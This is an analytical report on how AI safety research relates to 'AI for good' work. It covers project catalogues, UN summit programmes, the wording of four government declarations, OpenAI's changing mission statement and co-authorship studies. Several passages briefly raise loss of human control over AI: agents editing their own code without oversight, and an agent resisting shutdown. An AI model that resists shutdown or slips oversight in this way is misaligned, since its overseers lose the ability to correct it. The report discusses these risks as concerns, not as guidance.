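The newest catalogue, *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026), covers only AI agents, which are systems that plan or act toward a goal. It includes 112 papers, selected from 177 candidates found by searching four academic platforms for papers on each UN goal. Only 10 of the 112 appeared before 2020, and 79 appeared in 2023 or later.

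| Catalogue | Size | Most common goals | Tested or in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford database | 108 projects | Health | All, because the rules required it |
| McKinsey's library | About 160 uses | Health; peace and justice | About a third |
| Nemkova and colleagues | 112 papers | Peace and justice (39), health (22) | 28, of which 5 in the field |

The catalogues disagree most about the UN goal of peace, justice and strong institutions. It leads Nemkova and colleagues' list, but the Oxford researchers found fewer than five projects on it. They suggested that such problems may be harder to put into a form a computer can handle. The admission rules probably matter too, since one catalogue accepted proposals and the other required six months of use. Of the 39 papers on this goal, only one names a particular country, city, region or population, so much of the work may not have been put into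 practice.

The deployment figures are rough. Nemkova and colleagues had two language models label each paper from its title and abstract, and one of the researchers labelled 50 papers by hand. The researcher agreed with each model 70 per cent of the time on whether a system had reached real users, although the 50 included many papers that the researchers picked because the models disagreed. The figures would also leave out any test that the abstract doesn't mention. Still, the gap between 28 papers with any test and 5 with a field deployment is wide. The share with any test was about the same before 2023 (28 per cent) as afterwards (25 per cent).

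An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), also found that very few papers included field tests, fewer still led to routine use, and the projects that got that far were hard to sustain. Deployment is an imperfect measure of success, because a project can change how an agency works even if the agency later drops the software. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) therefore has separate categories for pilots and for results that people used to argue for a policy. Its list comes from the interviewees' own work, so it can't be used to estimate the field's success rate.

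### How much of this is technical safety work

Nobody has counted the technical safety work in these catalogues. The Oxford researchers sorted projects by UN goal. Nemkova and colleagues coded eight features of each paper, including the system's autonomy and how its makers evaluated it, but they did not code for safety research.

The reviews' admission rules would also exclude much safety research. A general method for detecting unfamiliar data, for example, would not qualify for the Oxford database because it is not a working social project. Nemkova and colleagues left out purely theoretical work with no identifiable system. A low count of safety projects would therefore partly reflect these rules.

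The projects' work provides better evidence. The Oxford researchers found that most of the 108 projects they reviewed repurposed AI tools that universities or companies had already developed. Adapting a tool carefully can protect many people from its mistakes without producing a method that others can use. Nemkova and colleagues found little systematic discussion of failures, abandoned deployments or harm discovered during testing. Together, these findings suggest that technical safety work makes up a small share of what the projects do.

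The Oxford rule against projects with evidence of harm also excludes the failures that safety researchers would most like to study. IBM's cancer software is one such failure, although as a commercial product it might not have qualified anyway. Its developers trained it on synthetic data and American medical protocols, and it handled messy patient records and other countries' medical practices poorly. It gave wrong diagnoses and unsuitable treatment advice, and hospitals rejected it.

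Floridi and colleagues' advice to designers is closer to safety research. They recommended testing a system's assumptions and introducing it in stages, so that early mistakes affect few people. They also wanted safeguards against people who manipulate the data a system relies on. For example, if a school gets extra money when software predicts that many pupils will drop out, its staff have a reason to record more absences. Designers who follow this advice use safety methods but don't necessarily develop new ones.

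### A health adviser in Kiswahili

One project from Bogdan-Martin's keynote shows the difference between applying a safety method and developing one. She asked her audience to imagine a woman late in pregnancy who asks a chatbot about swollen legs. If she asked in English, it would probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If she asked in Kiswahili, it might tell her not to worry, because AI systems often do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system that runs offline on modest devices and tuned it for Kiswahili. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition run by ITU and Zindi, a platform for AI contests. Bogdan-Martin gave no results from clinics.

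The chatbot's problem is distributional shift, one of the five in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An average score can easily hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 95 per cent of 9,500 English questions correctly but only 60 per cent of 500 Kiswahili questions, for an overall score of 93 per cent. Developers can find the gap by testing each language separately, and narrow it by training on more Kiswahili. Both techniques are standard, so a system like Adegoke's could be very valuable to patients and still give safety researchers nothing new except data.

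Conditions that nobody tested are harder to deal with. A common safeguard is to send a nurse the questions that a system is least sure about. Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the nurse has time to check 200. If those 200 include 70 of the mistakes, 30 wrong answers reach patients. In a region with an unfamiliar dialect, the same system might get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, with its confidence unrelated to whether it is right. The nurse's 200 questions would then be no better than a random sample, so they would contain about 60 of the mistakes, and about 240 wrong answers would reach patients.

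A method that kept the system's confidence reliable in new conditions would be technical safety work, and makers of self-driving cars could use it too. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to Percy Liang and Thomas Dietterich funded this kind of research. A health project could also produce such a method, but its partners mainly want a service that works. They would probably be satisfied if the engineers collected recordings of the new dialect and retrained the system, which would help the clinic but not solve the general problem.

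Health projects could contribute to safety research more easily by publishing their failures. Researchers often have to invent test cases, and real questions that a system got wrong after it moved to a new region would make a better test than most. Nemkova and colleagues want journals and conferences to reward such reports.

### Criticism of the word "good"

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, has argued that computer scientists often leave the "good" in AI for social good undefined. A literature review from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, supports this. It found very few papers with a concise definition, and described the definitions as often "broad, aspirational, and hollow". In one paper, social good meant human well-being on a large scale. That definition doesn't help much when people disagree about what is good. If software predicts which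 tenants will miss their rent, a city could use it to offer them help or to warn their landlords, and officials might call either use good for housing.

The Oxford researchers reply by using the UN goals as the standard. Governments have agreed on these goals, which come with 169 more specific targets. The researchers' definition also excludes systems that introduce new harms or worsen inequality. This answers the complaint that the term has no content, but it does not settle who should decide when two goals conflict. Nemkova and colleagues grouped 47 papers under institutional and social goals, and none named a specific place. Courts and benefits offices work very differently across countries, so it is hard to tell whom the systems in these papers would serve.

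The vagueness has probably done little to dilute safety research, because few people describe a crop or health project as AI safety. The risk of dilution is greater when one budget covers both kinds of work, as in the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme.

### Company reputations and the 2025 keynote

Critics also accuse AI for good of improving the reputations of technology companies. The best-known dispute concerns Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and was a keynote speaker at the 2025 summit. Hours before her talk, the organisers asked her to remove some slides, according to *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025). *Daily Brief* (Jefford, 2025) reported the accusation that the summit had censored criticism of Israel and of big technology companies over the war in Gaza.

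Birhane did give the talk. According to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she argued that algorithms consistently harm marginalised communities, and used software that allocates welfare as a main example. Afterwards, in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she asked whether the summit was "Good PR for big tech corporations". ITU replied that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views. Coda Story, which published an edited version of her account, noted that ITU did not deny demanding cuts.

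Nobody therefore seems to dispute that the request was made, and ITU's general welcome to speakers doesn't explain it. The episode is fairly good evidence that the organisers would restrict what a critic showed on their stage, but weaker evidence that they did so for the companies' sake, since a UN agency also has diplomatic reasons to be nervous about a talk that mentions Gaza.

Companies' prominence at the summit is easier to document. ITU's 2026 programme includes a welcome reception with Amazon Web Services and a networking breakfast with Google Cloud. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, co-chairs the summit's new Global Commission with Rwanda's president. Richardson, who reported on the event, described it as more of an opportunity for companies, academics and countries to show off their latest applications, robots and cars.

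Defenders can fairly reply that a project may flatter its sponsor and still be useful. Microsoft, ITU and two partners developed a connectivity map for disaster warnings, and its value depends on whether it helps warnings reach people. The organisers also included critics in the 2026 programme, which had a talk by Joy Buolamwini and Ayah Bdeir on the human costs of today's AI. But Aula and Bowles point out in *Stepping back from Data and AI for Good* that such initiatives influence what people think computing can do for society. Audiences who see mostly successful demonstrations may expect too much of the technology, even if every demonstration is honest.

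### Safety at the 2026 summit

Safety had a visible place at the 2026 summit. The programme from ITU lists these events, among others:

- A workshop of just over three hours on testing and verifying frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The speakers included researchers from the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes.
- A day of workshops on international governance and standards, held by IASEAI, the association for safe and ethical AI. Its president is Stuart Russell.
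- An exercise in which participants worked through a cabinet-level response to a disruption involving AI. The listed contributors included the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation RAND Europe.
- A half-hour session in which Yoshua Bengio discussed technical and social safeguards.
- A 40-minute debate with Roman Yampolskiy.

The testing workshop was closest to technical safety work, while the others dealt more with policy or with explaining the risks. Together they were a small part of a four-day programme that also included a film festival and a robotics final for 68 student teams. According to ITU's account, a summit panel had already discussed how people might lose control of AI in 2025.

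Bogdan-Martin gave unusual prominence to the risk of losing control of AI in her 2026 keynote. She said that agents may soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She also mentioned a warning that the next AI system could be the last people can control. Her main technical proposal was standards for giving AI agents verifiable identities. ITU announced a group to work on these identities and on keeping agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable.

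A verified identity would let a hospital check whose agent is asking for a patient's records, but it would not stop that agent from resisting shutdown. The group's work on behaviour could be more relevant to that problem, but so far ITU has announced only that it will develop frameworks.

Governments discussed safety at a separate meeting earlier that week, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities there, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The summit that followed focused on putting principles into practice.

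### Whether AI for good competed with safety research

AI for good seems to have grown alongside safety research, with some overlap at its public events. Russell, Bengio and Yampolskiy were already well known for their work on safety when they came to Geneva in 2026 to talk about it. There is also an indirect financial link. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave a grant to IASEAI, which held its day of workshops at the summit the following year. The grant may not have paid for the workshops, but if it did, money from a beneficial AI funder brought safety to an AI for good audience.

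The projects rely mostly on partner organisations and other kinds of support. Companies often contribute their own products, such as cloud licences for charities, which can't be used to pay safety researchers. Safety spending also grew quickly while AI for good was expanding, so AI for good does not seem to have deprived safety research of money.

Competition for young engineers is more plausible, because AI for good projects and safety research need many of the same skills. The catalogues list projects and papers but not the careers of the people behind them, so they can't show how often someone chose a health or farming project over safety research.

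## Summit declarations and OpenAI's mission statement

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI and issued a joint declaration at each. OpenAI's nonprofit has described its mission on a US tax form every year since 2016. The word "safety" or "safe" eventually disappeared from both series, while the language of benefit remained. These changes are good evidence of what the writers chose to include, but much weaker evidence of what researchers did. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name and then set up a large programme of alignment research, and OpenAI disbanded its best-known safety team while its stated mission was still to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".

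### Four summit declarations

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their concerns included unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They resolved to support an international network for research on the safety of such systems. None of the three later declarations mentions alignment in this sense.

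The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) gives priority to access to AI, jobs, market competition and energy use. India held the fourth summit in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and the trustworthiness of AI systems.

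The table shows how often four words appear per thousand words of each text, with the number of uses in brackets. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". They leave out the word "safe", titles, headings and lists of countries.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
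| "Benefit" | 1.8 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 1.3 (1) | 4.5 (4) |
| "Inclusive" | 5.3 (6) | 2.9 (2) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The texts are so short that a second "risk" in the Paris statement would have doubled its rate for that word. The small rise in "safety" between Bletchley and Seoul therefore means little, but the fall in "risk" from 18 uses to none is too large to be an accident. "Safety" became less common only in Paris, where two of its four uses refer to what the earlier summits achieved.

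Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, pointed out that the Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". It does not use "safe" either.

A count of zero exaggerates the change, because about 100 of the declaration's 891 words are on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and robustness is part of technical safety work. The signatories also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. If safety researchers contribute to it and developers use it, it could do more for safety than another warning about catastrophe.

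The Delhi signatories avoided promising much. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in their declaration, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, although its signatories did not state this repeatedly.

The figures for "inclusive" show that word counts can mislead. Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the global south, yet its declaration is the only one of the four without the word. The signatories clearly still wanted to include poorer countries, and they expressed the idea in other ways, such as by using "access" six times. The count for "safety" is less misleading, because "secure" and "security" appear three times in total and the signatories did not describe any specific way in which an AI system might do harm.

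### Crowding out or a wider membership

In Bologa's account for CEPA, growth displaced safety as governments went from treating AI as a hazard to treating it as an economic asset. The Paris summit became a contest over spending, with France alone announcing €109 billion, and the main promise in Delhi was "growth and diffusion — not restraint".

The education company DeepLearning.AI welcomed the same change in its article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), which described Delhi as a decisive move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. According to Fortune (2026), many people had hoped the summit would help middle powers influence AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not collect most of the gains. Some left with mixed feelings because the summit produced plenty of investment but few binding commitments.

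The summits' membership widened. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and none took part in the Seoul leaders' declaration, but seven endorsed the Paris statement and twelve the Delhi one. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable models, so most governments can do little about testing them. A health minister in Senegal, for example, has more immediate reasons to care about affordable computing and trained staff. Senegal would still suffer from a global catastrophe, however, so a wider membership justifies adding subjects to the agenda but not removing safety from it.

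Countries that joined after Bletchley can't fully explain the change in wording. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi declaration. Those 26 governments had accepted strong language about risk in 2023. By 2026 they had either changed their priorities or accepted a weaker text for the sake of broad agreement, and it is unclear from the declaration which.

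The United States and the United Kingdom probably did change their priorities. Both had changed governments since Bletchley, and Business Standard (2025) reported that both refused to sign the Paris statement. According to Bologa, they feared that the statement would slow innovation and complained that it did too little on security. A year later, both endorsed the Delhi declaration, which has even less about risk. This suggests that they were not holding out for stronger language on safety in general, although the Delhi passage on security may have satisfied the British.

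The way governments negotiate also favours weak wording. A host who wants the United States, China, Russia and Iran to endorse the same text has to remove whatever any of them strongly dislikes. A declaration endorsed by 90 countries may omit something that most of them would have signed. FLI's rule at Asilomar, which kept only principles that 90 per cent of participants supported, had a similar effect.

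The Delhi declaration is about 240 words shorter than the Bletchley one, so its drafters had room for a paragraph on risk. More plausibly, other topics crowded risk out of the attention of ministers and companies. At Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to explain how they would assess and limit severe risks. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies made voluntary commitments in Delhi too, but the first of these was about gathering evidence on how people use AI in practice. The new promises didn't cancel the old ones, but they show that the hosts and companies had put their effort into something else.

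### The safety report and the renamed institutes

Besides its declaration, the Bletchley summit started two projects whose progress people can follow directly. In a statement to Parliament, the British government described a "State of the Science" report, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It also announced what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute.

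Bengio's project became the International AI Safety Report. He and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second one in February 2026, each shortly before the next summit. They adopted this short title for the January 2025 edition, just before a summit whose organisers had replaced "safety" with "action". Experts therefore continued to assess the risks for governments while the declarations contained less and less about them. Because the report reviews existing studies, its survival is evidence that governments still received scientific advice on safety, but not that they paid for more experiments.

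According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the British institute originally had three functions: testing advanced systems, doing foundational safety research and sharing information. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to stop working on bias or freedom of speech.

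Dropping bias from the institute's work was a change, because in 2023 the government had used a method for finding bias in training data as its example of testing. Bias can be an unintended harm, so the institute gave up one kind of technical safety work. It continued to support alignment research, and launched a fund for it, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, five months after the change of name. The institute is one of the larger public funders of safety research, but a search for institutes with "safety" in their names would miss it.

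The British government removed the word "safety" from the name of an organisation that continued to do much of the same work, so a count based on names would show a fall in safety work that did not happen.

The American change seems to have gone further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials emphasised national security and the competitiveness of American companies. The centre still tests models, and later that year it compared systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and checked how easily an attacker could take control of an AI agent. Such tests are useful to safety researchers, but they also help the government argue that customers should buy American systems. It is hard to tell from a few published tests whether the centre does more or less safety research than its predecessor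 would have done.

Governments also agreed in Seoul to form an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. They attached the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to the declaration as an annex. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, while the Japanese and Korean institutes have kept it. These organisations work together on testing, and their names differ largely for political reasons.

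Budgets and staff lists from before and after each change of name would be a better test. The British budget, for example, could stay the same while ten researchers moved from bias to cybersecurity or alignment. A move to alignment would add ten people to research on controlling AI systems, while a move to cybersecurity would add little to it.

### OpenAI's mission from 2016 to 2024

Most American charities must file a yearly form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and state their mission near the start of it. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, pointed out that this statement has some legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. The forms are public, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page indexes OpenAI's. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, transcribed every version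 of the mission statement for Fortune.

| Tax years | Wording on benefit | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2020 | "most likely to benefit humanity" | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | "safely benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
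| 2024 | "benefits all of humanity" | None |

OpenAI's mission statement has dropped other subjects besides safety. In 2018 OpenAI removed a sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing its plans openly. The 2021 version changed the aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it directly. The 2024 version also omitted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which every earlier version included. Every version contains some form of the word "benefit".

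OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement in its tax return for 2022, kept it in the return for 2023 and dropped it from the next. Press accounts disagree about when the word first appeared, and Gioino wrote incorrectly that it was in every filing before the latest. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 has "safe AI technology" but not "safely", and Willison's comparison and Gioino's own transcript both lack the word for 2021. Claims Journal (2026) correctly quotes the 2022 mission, which includes it. Gioino's headline also counts one change too many, since her transcripts contain six versions and therefore five changes.

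The loss of "safe" is more significant than the loss of "safely", because "safe" had been on all eight forms from 2016 to 2023 and "safely" on only two. Removing both words did more than return OpenAI to its earlier mission, which had always included safe AI technology.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and share the benefits. Its public charter gives this explanation some support, since it stated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in 2018, about seven years before the new wording appeared on the tax form. But the charter also makes specific commitments on safety, while the mission on the tax form is a single sentence.

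The timing makes the change look less routine. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, only weeks after the company restructured. Although the form covers 2024, it gives the mission OpenAI chose to state after outside investors had gained a larger role.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks OpenAI is now putting profit ahead of safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The second argument is stronger because it depends on the missions' wording rather than on guesses about motives.

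OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the interests of shareholders, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is a real restriction, but it makes the wording of the mission more important. An AI that caused a catastrophe would clearly not benefit all of humanity, but the mission statement gives less guidance on smaller harms. If a new model would help millions of students but also give some users dangerous medical advice, the directors could argue that releasing it served the mission, and a critic could no longer reply that the mission called for safe technology.

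### OpenAI's safety staff and grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them was Jan Leike, who had worked with Paul Christiano on learning from human preferences. He complained publicly that safety had become less important at the company than new products.

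OpenAI signed its tax form for 2023 on 13 November 2024, six months after it disbanded the team. The mission statement on that form still included both "safe" and "safely", so its wording was a poor sign of the most visible cut in OpenAI's safety research.

The form for 2024 has the opposite mismatch. Its mission line omits safety, but its description of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The work it lists includes:

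- A Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations, and OpenAI adopted them.
- Deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of written safety rules.
- Two papers on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults.

OpenAI has an interest in making this list look impressive, and the committee on it is not research. But deliberative alignment and automated red teaming are clearly technical safety work, and they appear on the same form as the shortened mission.

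The nonprofit's grants also grew as the mission changed, from $75,000 in 2021 to $363,333 in 2022, $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024. On the forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described the charities it supported as focused on "technology, economic impact and justice". On the form for 2024, where it also dropped "safe" from its mission, OpenAI changed this description to "AI research, safety, and economic impact" and mentioned grants for alignment research.

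The grants are a small part of OpenAI's activity and cover several other subjects, so they don't show that safety research grew overall. The forms also can't be used to count safety staff, because the nonprofit employed one person in 2024 and OpenAI's safety researchers work for the companies it controls.

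## Co-authorship and citation studies

Several groups have mapped or counted published papers, which record research more directly than mission statements do. Their maps suggest that people who publish on AI safety mostly work separately from people who publish on AI ethics, though less so than the best-known figure implies. AI ethics here means research on bias, accountability, privacy and other social effects of AI, a much larger field than machine ethics. The maps show little about "beneficial AI" programmes, because nobody has yet traced how often current alignment papers build on those programmes' founding texts.

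### How Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to screen each title and abstract, which left the 6,442 papers whose main topic was safety or ethics.

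The language model was necessary because the keywords accepted too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But the safety list also accepted 41 per cent of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list accepted 56 per cent. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

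Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. An abstract with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. By this measure, 44.6 per cent of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9 per cent purely about ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed.

The labels therefore depend on vocabulary. "Machine ethics" is on the ethics list, while "human feedback", "interpretability" and even "testing" are on the safety list. A project like Vincent Conitzer's on moral judgment would count as ethics if its abstract mentioned machine ethics, and as mixed if it also mentioned human feedback. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to reject papers that apply AI to an ethical problem in another field, so most "AI for good" projects are missing.

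### Links within and between the two groups

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, people's tendency to work with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same group. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about a fifth of the total. Overall, 83.1 per cent of links were within a group, compared with 73.5 per cent of links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent of links involving an ethics researcher.

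A small invented network shows why the overall figure is higher than both of the others. Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety, and each pair has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dan, Eve and Fay work on ethics. Dan has written with Eve, and Eve with Fay, which makes two more links. Cat and Dan have also written a paper together.

Five of the six links (83 per cent) stay within a group. Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three (75 per cent) stay within safety. Of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two (67 per cent) stay within ethics. The link between Cat and Dan counts once in the overall total, but it counts against both groups in their separate totals. In the same way, the real figures correspond to about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the groups, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, stay within a group.

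Whether 83 per cent is high depends on what chance would produce. Suppose we keep the six links but assign three safety labels and three ethics labels to the six people at random. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 would share a label, so on average 40 per cent of the links would stay within a group. For two large groups of equal size, the average is close to 50 per cent. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that chance did not explain the real figure.

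However, the method itself produces some of the difference. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who have only written together always get the same label. Shuffling breaks that connection, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

A second problem is how to classify the 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors who have worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each of them to one side, so the 83 per cent describes collaborations between people who lean towards the same subject. They describe the figure as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, so if the network contained only such people, no link would cross the divide and homophily would be 100 per cent.

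### How much depends on a few people

According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but in the detailed results this figure is for authors, not papers. It is based on the shortest chain of co-authors between two people, such as the chain from Ann to Dan through Cat in the invented network. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers.

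With shuffled labels, the same authors account for 86.4 per cent. The concentration is therefore mostly a feature of AI research in general, where a few people have very many co-authors, rather than of safety and ethics in particular.

The length of the chains is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is lower still, at 15.0 per cent, so ethics looks more like a loose collection of small groups than one closed group.

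Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that share an author. Of these links, 71.2 per cent joined papers in the same group, but for safety papers the figure was 46.5 per cent. A safety paper was thus more likely to share an author with an ethics paper than with another safety paper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities are isolated from each other.

### What the network leaves out

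The co-authorship network cannot show whether the positive programmes brought safety and ethics researchers together or drove them apart. It begins in 2020, five years after FLI made its first grants, and there is no earlier network to compare it with. It does not identify FLI's grantees or conference attendees. It also measures collaboration rather than influence, since a safety researcher can use and cite a fairness method without working with its inventor.

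The choice of conferences also matters. About a fifth of the papers come from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, whose authors have less reason to submit to a general machine learning conference. The collection includes only one comparable venue for safety, which supplied 112 papers.

A better test of the 2015 grants would compare co-authorship in the five years before and after them. If FLI shared the names of its unsuccessful applicants, researchers could check whether grant winners later worked with more people from the other field than those applicants did.

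The yearly totals are some evidence against displacement. In the version Roytburg and Miller published in 2026, safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Both fields could recruit from a growing supply of authors. Some people may still have moved from one field to the other, and they would be among the mixed authors.

### Whether the two fields discuss each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It compares 1,775 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers drawn from an earlier review and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. It found that 75 per cent of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics.

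A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, and from 1 to 4 for how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which gives four categories:

| Category | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
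| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two fields, but only about 2 per cent did.

The figure of 95.4 per cent needs some care because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts ordinary specialists as disengaged. Someone who writes about why a car's camera misreads dirty road signs, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in lending. The researchers also chose their papers from sources at opposite ends of the debate and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research.

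The figures for the smaller categories are approximate. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the language model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and sometimes changed their own scores.

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the two fields meet most directly over values. Moral reasoning is a topic in 31 per cent of the bridging papers but only 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers start from a safety method, such as learning a reward model from human feedback, and discuss whose values it should learn. Some of the confrontational papers express doubt that disputed values can be combined into a single target at all. Machine ethics, Stuart Russell's value alignment project and Conitzer's moral judgment project all dealt with values, so those programmes were at least working in the area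 where the two fields meet most directly.

None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, a topic in 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. That is a missed opportunity, because a fix for one problem can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups, which a safety team that measured only toxicity would miss.

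### The distraction and scoping arguments

Roytburg and Miller think the separation stems from two disagreements, which they call the distraction argument and the scoping argument, although they cannot test this with their network.

Critics on the ethics side make the distraction argument, which is that AI safety displaces work on ethics. They argue that a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already does, mostly to people with little power, and that work on fairness is put off until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk.

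Safety researchers can reply that a catastrophe would hurt the same people, and that a donor worried about human extinction would probably not have paid for audits of welfare software instead. They can also deny that safety research is mainly about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that much of the work addresses practical faults in current systems.

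These replies are more convincing about money than about attention, because donors can increase their budgets but a minister's time is limited. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias research and kept alignment research. This seems to support the critics, though there is no sign that the institute dropped bias research to free staff for alignment.

Some ethics researchers add that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. This argument was stronger in 2022, when it appeared in one of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, than it is now that AI systems are far more capable.

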